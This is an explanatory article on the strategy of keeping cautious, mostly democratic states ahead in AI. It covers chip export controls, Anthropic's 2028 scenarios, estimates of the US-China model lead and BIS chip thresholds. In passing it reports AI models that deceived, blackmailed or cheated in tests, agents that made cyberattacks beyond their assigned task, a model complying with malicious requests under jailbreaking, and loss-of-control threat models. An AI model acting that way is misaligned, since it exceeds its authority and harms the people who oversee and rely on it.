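# Keeping cautious states ahead in AI: chip export controls, model security and immigration policy

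## What the strategy is and the argument for it

Keeping cautious states ahead is a strategy for reducing the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want a group of careful states, most of them democracies, to build the most capable AI systems first, keep their lead, and use it to make the technology safe. In practice the United States leads the group, and the rival supporters have in mind is China. The strategy's main tools are export controls on computer chips (laws that ban sales of listed goods to foreign buyers or require a license for them), protection of AI models against theft and copying, and immigration policy that attracts researchers. Some critics who fear AI as much as the supporters do think the strategy makes a catastrophe more likely.

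### Frontier AI, its dangers and the race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. To train one, a company uses many thousands of specialised chips to adjust a huge set of numbers, called model weights, until the model's answers improve. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. For more than a decade, models have improved fairly predictably as developers added compute, and only a few firms in a few countries can make the best chips. This makes chips an attractive target for controls. They are also physical objects that a government can stop at a border, whereas researchers can emigrate and anyone can copy a data set.

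The catastrophes in question are harms on the scale of a society or the world. The strategy's best-known advocate in the industry is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. His early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of one model, each better than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. These copies might pursue aims their makers never intended, which people in the field call loss of control. Terrorists might use them to make a biological weapon, and a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Amodei also lists economic upheaval, which this strategy does little about. War between the countries competing over AI belongs on the list as well.

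Small versions of the first problem already exist. Amodei cites models that deceived, blackmailed or cheated in tests. In September 2026 he also pointed to an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A race makes these dangers worse because being careful takes time. Suppose two companies would each like to spend six months testing a new model. Each expects the other to skip the tests and release first, so both skip them. The same reasoning can lead two governments to skip precautions. This can happen even if safety adds only a tenth to the cost of development, because with enough competitors, somebody will refuse to spend the extra money.

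### Where the idea came from

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, proposed an early and fairly modest version of the strategy in 2022. He compared AI development to a race through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the racers. A racer who runs too fast sets off a mine, but one who runs too slowly lets someone less careful get ahead and set it off instead. Karnofsky divided the racers, both companies and governments, into the cautious, who take the risk of misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) very seriously, and the incautious. He hoped the cautious would always have enough combined power to stop the others from releasing dangerous systems, or at least to limit the damage. He did not simply tell careful people to stay out of the race, because everyone else would then soon have the strongest systems. Staying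 ahead was one of several measures he wanted, along with safety research, tests of how dangerous a system is, deals between rivals to avoid racing, secrecy about some findings, and worldwide monitoring.

In a later interview, with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025, Karnofsky rejected the common view of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some developers race because they want to, and they would still want to if the rival were far behind, though they could no longer use it as an excuse.

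Another argument came from security studies, where the worry was authoritarian government rather than losing control of AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the United States should work through its allies to protect democracy and liberal values in the age of AI, and that a network of allies has an advantage over any country acting alone.

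The two strands came together in 2024 under the name "entente", a diplomatic term for a friendly understanding between states. Amodei used it in an essay that year. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, quotes the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and adds that the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, also uses the term. In Amodei's passage, a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that back it (the carrot). Eventually even the adversaries find that they do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the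 moment when the Cold War ended in the democracies' favour.

Amodei's later version of the strategy differs from Karnofsky's minefield argument in two ways. Karnofsky distinguished the cautious from the reckless, while Amodei distinguished democracies from autocracies, and these divisions match only if democracies are in fact the cautious ones. In the passage that Tegmark quotes, Amodei also writes a good deal about power but nothing about using the advantage for safety.

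Tegmark objects above all to the strategy's call to scale quickly. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the AI race a suicide race because he expects companies to build human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it, in which case both sides lose whoever gets there first. His disagreement with Amodei is narrower than the rhetoric suggests, since both think that smarter-than-human AI could escape human control. Tegmark considers it highly unlikely that researchers will solve the problem in time if companies simply keep scaling. Amodei calls it a real risk that is hard to address, but thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. A good part of the dispute is about how much time researchers need to make AI safe, which nobody knows.

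In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close in some respects to the performance of American models at lower cost, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip controls mattered even more than before. A year later he wrote that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully, while still comfortably beating the autocracies. He does not think the delay can last longer, because China will eventually make its own chips.

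### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership" (May 2026). It tries to explain why Chinese models trail American ones by perhaps only several months, even though American and allied firms have far more compute than China's. Anthropic attributes this to the talent of Chinese researchers and to two workarounds. Chinese labs get controlled chips by smuggling them or by using them remotely in another country's data centre. They also practise distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic accuses them of doing it through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The company estimates that if governments closed both channels, the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

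In the first scenario they have done so. American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so when a US lab releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the extra time to set rules and norms for the technology. American AI runs much of the world economy, and defenders of computer networks gain on attackers. Talent keeps moving to where the most advanced AI is built, and Washington has leverage to bring Beijing into talks on AI governance.

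In the second scenario, which Anthropic expects if governments leave the loopholes open or relax the controls, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces, and its hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer markets because they cost less. With the two sides so close, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

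Anthropic asks policymakers to tighten controls on smuggling, overseas data centres and chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement; to act against distillation, including by passing a law that makes clear it is illegal; and to keep promoting American AI exports. Its requests do not include immigration, though other supporters of the strategy count it among the main tools. Anthropic mentions talent mainly as a strength of the Chinese labs, but in its first scenario the world's best researchers keep moving to where the most advanced AI is developed.

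Anthropic has money at stake here. Chinese labs compete with it, the copying it wants outlawed includes copying of its own models, and the exports it wants Washington to promote include its products. Chipmakers have the opposite interest, since controls cost them Chinese customers. Anthropic has also turned business away. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, reported that it had barred users in China and firms anywhere in the world with majority owners based there. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a ChinAI newsletter piece, makes a different criticism, that Anthropic treats its beliefs about the contest as dogma and ignores contrary evidence.

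A problem within the paper seems more serious than either point. In the good scenario the lead is growing, but a lead used for caution should shrink, since the leader slows down while the follower keeps going. Anthropic makes a reasonable case that a close race discourages care, but it never describes American labs in 2028 going slower than they could.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to use the lead to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, though he insists that the slowdown must not let Beijing overtake. If Chinese labs hold their present speed, a coalition that leads by eighteen months and slows by twelve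 will still be six months ahead when the dangerous systems arrive. The same slowdown would put a coalition that leads by only six months six months behind. Slowing by a year or two would also use up about the whole lead that Anthropic hoped to lock in by 2028, leaving no margin. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. The last step of his plan is coordination with the rest of the world.

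### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for the strategy needs all of the following.

1. Chip controls, security and talent policy can create a lead and hold it.
2. The states concerned can act together.
3. Those states are more careful than their rivals and would use the lead for safety.
4. Seeking the lead does not speed up the race, or destroy cooperation, by more than it gains.
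5. No available alternative is better.

Supporters' argument that policy can hold a lead rests mainly on hardware. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor in China's catching up that the United States can control. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4% of the computing power that Nvidia does in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The standard objection is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that labs find such methods by running experiments, which need compute, so a chip shortage slows that search too. Even if that is right, Amodei himself expects the lead to end, and the strategy works only if the dangerous period comes before then.

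The United States cannot carry out this strategy alone. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that the American share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that other countries now make 90% of the most advanced chips. He was warning against a similar decline in AI data centres, but the figures also imply that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms are essential to the supply chain, each have something close to a veto over the strategy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes to bind these countries with shared chips, common safety standards and mutual defence.

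The premise about care combines a claim about how companies behave today with a claim about what governments would do with a lead, and the evidence supports the first better. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models. These figures provide little evidence about whether a government eighteen months ahead would hold its companies back while investors and generals urged the opposite. In his ranking of actors who might misuse AI to seize power, Amodei himself puts democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth.

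Critics object most strongly that trying to stay ahead may provoke an arms race. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. The essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for leaving out the concept, and Tegmark thinks a Western entente virtually guarantees that China will race. Supporters reply that China was already racing. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and adds that Beijing is most likely to talk seriously about safety when the United States is far ahead. The timing of the chip programmes supports the first reply. The second is a forecast, and one could as easily predict that a government that is losing badly, and believes its rival means to keep it that way, will refuse to talk.

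One alternative is to stop developing AI. Amodei thinks this is hopeless because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies quit, and nobody has a means of enforcing a halt. Tegmark argues that a halt doesn't require countries to trust each other. He expects each country to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and to refuse to license human-level AI until its makers show that they can control it.

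The argument needs all five premises to hold. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. This understates the case for the strategy, because the premises are not independent and partial success still has value. A nine-month lead is better than none, and a leaky coalition may still slow a rival. Partial success is harder to imagine for the third premise, the intention to use the lead for safety. Without that intention, the other four premises describe a different policy.

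### Neighbouring strategies and a hard case

That policy is racing for national dominance. It uses many of the same tools, but its goal is the lead itself. US President Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when opposing a slowdown, according to a Reuters report cited by Kumari. Such a policy can still include allies. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for "an enduring global alliance" with matching export controls, MeriTalk reported, but a country could join that alliance without promising to build anything more slowly.

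In an agreed pause, rivals would stop or slow together under rules that each could check, so nobody would need to be ahead. In deterrence by threat of sabotage, each power warns that it will use cyberattacks or force to disable any rival project that comes close to decisive superiority. This requires neither a lead nor an agreement. Other plans fit none of these categories. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND publication, advises the United States to concentrate on surviving the race without strategic disaster, rather than trying to win or slow it.

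A state with an eighteen-month lead could restrict chip sales, guard its model weights and welcome foreign researchers, yet train and release models as fast, and with the same tests, as it would with no lead. On a loose reading, it might still be following the strategy, because its ordinary practices could be better than its rival's. It would also keep the strongest AI away from a government that might use it for repression, which matters a lot to anyone who fears permanent dictatorship more than loss of control. But it would do much less to prevent loss of control, because dangerous systems would arrive on the same date as they would without the lead, with no more safety work behind them.

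On the stricter reading, which fits the argument better, a state follows the strategy only if it intends to give up some speed in exchange for care. Nobody can see this intention in advance, because careful and careless leading states pass the same laws and make the same speeches until slowing down would require a sacrifice. A commitment that outsiders can check would help to tell them apart. The Indian Express describes one in Amodei's September plan, in which evaluators from outside the company, with access like an employee's, verify that a developer does what it claims.

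## What a lead in AI is and how large it is now

Amodei's plan for pacing treats a lead as a number of months that the coalition can use to proceed more carefully. Published estimates of the American lead over China range from under two months to nearly a year. Nobody knows the true figure, but much of the variation arises because people use "the lead" to mean different things.

### Several leads under one name

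The United States is ahead of China in compute, in the models its companies sell and, by a wider margin, in the models they have built but not yet released. It is much less clear who is ahead in adoption, meaning how widely firms and armed forces use AI. Anthropic's paper on 2028 also separates the lead in model intelligence from adoption and global distribution.

Even the size of the lead in compute depends on what is measured. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve figure that gives the United States about 74% of high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares companies and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the compute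 of the leading American labs at 16 times that of their Chinese rivals. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

All four figures can be right. National totals include chips that no AI lab uses, and production figures leave out the many American chips that Chinese firms buy or rent. The ratio between labs is the best guide to who will have the best model. The AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, expects a fivefold national advantage to put China only three to six months behind, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. A lead in electricity translates even less directly into a lead in AI. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that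 cheap power cannot replace missing chips.

Comparisons of models usually use release dates, which leaves out models a company hasn't released yet. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April as part of a restricted programme called Project Glasswing, and the public got a model of nearly the same ability, Claude Fable 5, only in early June. That is a delay of three and a half months, though the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 cautions in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the February version may have differed from the later one. The China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. A company can lose control of a model before releasing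 it, so the date of first internal use matters more for that risk than the release date.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's finding that Chinese developers built seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. But Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter, so the marketplace overstates China's share. Closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, also took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

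### Looking backward and looking forward

Analysts can convert a difference between models into months in two ways. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Analysts can measure the backward-looking gap from past results, but they have to forecast the forward-looking gap.

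Suppose the leader is D points ahead on some scale and steadily gains a points a year, while the follower steadily gains b. The backward-looking gap is then D/a years and the forward-looking gap is D/b years. With a 10-point difference, the backward-looking gap is six months if the leader gains 20 points a year, and the forward-looking gap is one year if the follower gains 10. The two gaps are equal only when both sides gain at the same rate. A sudden jump by the leader immediately lengthens the forward-looking gap but doesn't change the backward-looking gap, because the follower's level is the same.

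Most published figures measure past gaps. A coalition that plans to slow down needs to know how large the gap would be after the slowdown began, which past data can't show directly.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that in January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), warned that the gap might be widening. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Tang predicted China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. These forecasts are compatible, since a follower can quickly reach the leader's old level without ever overtaking it.

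### What the measurements show

The most cited figure comes from Epoch AI, which finds that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results on more than 50 tests into one number, using a method also used to score school tests. Each test has a difficulty d and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model of ability c should score 1/(1 + e^(−a(c−d))) on it, so it gets half marks when its ability equals the test's difficulty. A model's index value is the c that best fits all of its scores. A hard test on which strong models differ therefore counts for more than an easy one that they all pass.

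The result is rough for any single model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025 with an index value of 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so Alibaba was about five months behind. But Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 140 to 153, so it could have been ahead of GPT-5, which was seven weeks old and scored 150, or behind o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January. The average over several years is more reliable than any single comparison.

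The gap in index points has varied widely. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, reads Epoch's chart as showing the gap at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 points by November 2025. Its report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, adds that the index can't separate China's own progress from gains through copying.

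Government testers have produced similar numbers for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, one to four months more than the UK estimate.

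Mozilla's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months is based on the length of tasks that models can finish. METR, a research nonprofit, times human experts on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models handle tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours. It also found that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year, but trends this short are a poor basis for forecasts. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

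Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports the smallest gap of all. It concludes that the performance gap "has effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). That number comes from a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like chess ratings, in which only differences have meaning, so a percentage of the total means little. The best models score around 1,500 points, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Last year's models could also answer many of the questions people ask chatbots well, and voters can't see a difference in ability when the question is too easy to reveal it.

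The choice of test matters as much for a single model. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July 2026. scaling01 put it about 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's, though many people thought it showed that China had caught up. Agent tasks and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese labs are strongest on those. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot listed, but the list included no tests of cyberattack, biology or other dangerous abilities. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old. Broad and difficult tests matter most for judging catastrophic risk, and they show the larger gap.

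Projecting the same data forward gives a longer lag. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch's scale and Kimi K3 at 155.5. The trend for Chinese models as a group reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in the last days of December 2026, close to Tang's forecast. If a Chinese model matched Mythos then, the lag would be ten months counted from the day Anthropic's staff first had the model, or six and a half counted from the release of Fable 5.

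The lead seems to have widened this autumn. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leading closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which explains part of the jump. Epoch compared Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 and found a gap of six to seven months, and Tom's Hardware expects as much as nine if restrictions on renting chips and on distillation hold. A fair estimate for December 2026 is six or seven months for released models and perhaps eight or nine if unreleased ones are included.

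### From sixteen times the compute to seven months

A seven-month lag is shorter than one might expect for a country whose labs have a sixteenth of the compute. IFP has tried to explain why, and ChinaTalk sets out IFP's estimate.

IFP starts with the 16-fold ratio, which already includes the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, it concludes that this ratio alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months to the lead.

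A lead in compute can be expressed as a lead in time because better AI methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's current level once that requirement has halved four times. If each halving takes h months and the leader has R times as much compute, the expected lag is h × log₂R months. With h at 3.25 and R at 16, the lag is 13 months.

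Other evidence on h suggests a somewhat shorter lag. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis scores. Its analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, finds that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every 2 to 2.9 months, depending on how one averages. Four halvings would then take 8 to 12 months.

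IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of the 13 months, or half, through distillation. The evidence is rather scarce and includes experiments in which DeepSeek trained small models on the outputs of R1. 80,000 Hours equates the gain from distillation to having four times as many chips. The two estimates agree, because four times the chips is two doublings, each worth 3.25 months. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is close to the seven that Epoch observes.

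The match is less impressive than it looks. If copying were worth only twice the chips, the remaining lag would be nearly ten months, which is within the range Epoch has recorded. If it were worth eight times the chips, the lag would be just over three months, only slightly below that range. Epoch's analysis of the R1 experiments found that distillation saved several times the compute on a test of science questions and multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. Some of the models behind MIRI's halving times presumably learned from stronger models, so a lag worked out from those times may already include some of the benefit of copying, which would then be counted twice.

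Experts disagree about how much copying narrows the gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation (Hindustan Times, *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*), which is close to IFP's estimate. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that other factors matter at least as much. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people have oversold distillation's effect and denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. ChinaTalk thinks IFP's figure understates China's total gain from following, because a follower also buys training data more cheaply a few months later and adopts techniques that the leaders have already proved. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without any of this help.

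This dispute matters more to the strategy than the headline gap does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into those it develops itself and those it derives from the United States, and ask how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. If the derived share is large, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. If it is small, China would continue at nearly its present speed, and the lead would shrink by about a month for each month of American delay.

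### Whether a lead in models becomes power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a historical reason to doubt that a seven-month lead would bring the coalition much power, even if the coalition kept it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which eventually change almost every industry, shift the balance between great powers as they spread slowly across the whole economy. The country that adopts them most widely therefore gains more than the country that invents them first. Germany led the world in chemistry at the end of the nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips but did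 not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

Turning a new technology into productivity gains usually takes decades. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of their productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors. A seven-month lead in AI is very short by comparison.

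Many observers think China has understood this. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world than in reaching human-level AI first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns in *Two Loops* (2026) that China's cheap open models are speeding up adoption worldwide and helping its labs improve faster. Armed forces can use second-best models too. Researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army have published work on distilling leading models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. Ding himself, however, has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. Qian complains more generally that people mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for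 achievements.

Ding's argument weakens the hope of lasting dominance, Amodei's "eternal 1991", more than it weakens the plan to buy time for safety. Some dangerous abilities also need hardly any adoption. A small team with a model that finds software flaws can attack a power grid without first retraining a nation's engineers. According to ChinaTalk, fear of what Mythos could do in cyberattacks pushed the White House into a de facto licensing system for frontier models. A few months of exclusive access to such a model is a real advantage for both defence and attack.

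A more ambitious reply to Ding is that AI can speed up AI research, so a small lead compounds. A company with more compute can run more copies of its best AI as researchers, and Epoch thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays fixed. In April 2026 it judged the gains perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years. By 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing evidence that this might happen sooner. Electricity did not help people improve electrical technology nearly this quickly, so the decades-long timescales in Ding's cases may be a poor guide to who builds the most powerful AI systems, even if they remain a good guide to economic growth.

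Compounding progress doesn't by itself make the lead longer in months. If each side's speed depended only on how good its own AI was, the follower would make the same progress as the leader seven months later, and the lag would stay at seven months however fast both went. But if AI made research six times as fast, those seven months would contain three and a half years of progress at the old rate. For the lag to grow, the leader needs some further advantage, and 16 times the compute is a plausible one, since AIs doing research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas.

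Followers also get some of the benefit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) notes that MiniMax says its own model helped with its training. A follower that can copy the leader's results also gains from the leader's faster research, unless the leader keeps its best models in-house for longer than the few months that American companies do now.

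## How chip export controls work

The American lead in AI models comes largely from a lead in compute, which US export law helps keep large. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules, has changed them every year since, often because buyers or sellers had found a way around the previous version.

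### Why chips are the usual target

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that they are hard to hide. By June 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre held about 230,000, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Sellers also know how many chips they ship and to whom, so a government can cap that number and check compliance afterwards.

Very few companies are involved in producing the chips in dispute. Nvidia and AMD design most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and three firms make almost all of it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

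BIS can regulate chips from TSMC's main factories, which are in Taiwan, through its foreign direct product rule. The rule gives BIS authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, and every advanced chip factory uses some. A covered chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

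A chip that requires a license can still be exported if BIS approves the seller's application. BIS decides under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or a case-by-case review. The government can therefore tighten or loosen the controls by changing which chips need a license or by changing how it treats applications. In 2025 it used both methods, one to tighten the controls and the other to loosen them.

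### What the controls cover

Limits on finished chips affect what China can buy now. They would matter much less if Chinese factories could make equally good chips in large numbers, so the October 2022 rules also covered chipmaking equipment and restricted how Americans may help Chinese firms produce advanced chips. The equipment also needs regular maintenance, and ASML sends engineers to service its machines. A ban on servicing would reduce the output of machines China already owns, which a ban on sales cannot do.

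The United States began restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. An H100, the Nvidia chip used to train many of the leading models of recent years, has five stacks of this memory, and the later H200 has six. According to IFP, China cannot make enough memory stacks or processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating). A shortage of either limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish.

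Controls on remote access to chips in other countries' data centres came last, after Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and several other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

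### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip calculates, and performance density measures how much of that speed the designer has packed into each square millimetre of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines them this way:

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
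- performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, as it does on datasheets, so TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. If a chip handles several bit lengths, BIS takes the highest result. It ignores the higher speeds that makers advertise for data full of zeros, which the chip can skip. Die area covers only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors.

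A data-centre chip falls under the rule if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Chips that meet either of the top two conditions need a license. For chips that meet only one of the other conditions, the 2023 rule let the seller notify BIS and go ahead if BIS did not object within 25 days. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

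The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, shows how closely a company can fit a product to these limits.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (square millimetres) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |

The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit, and its density is more than three times the top limit. IFP's statement that the H100 and H200 exceed the threshold by almost ten times is correct only for the 1,600 TPP threshold, which applies in combination with a density limit.

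BIS added a density threshold in 2023 to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. If Nvidia divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under the 4,800 threshold. But each would still need a license because its density would be 19.4.

The H20 narrowly avoids the controls, with a TPP of 2,368 against a threshold of 2,400 and a density of 2.9 against 3.2. SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. Nvidia stayed below the thresholds partly by disabling 41% of the processor cores, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*. The disabled silicon still counts towards the die area, which lowers the density.

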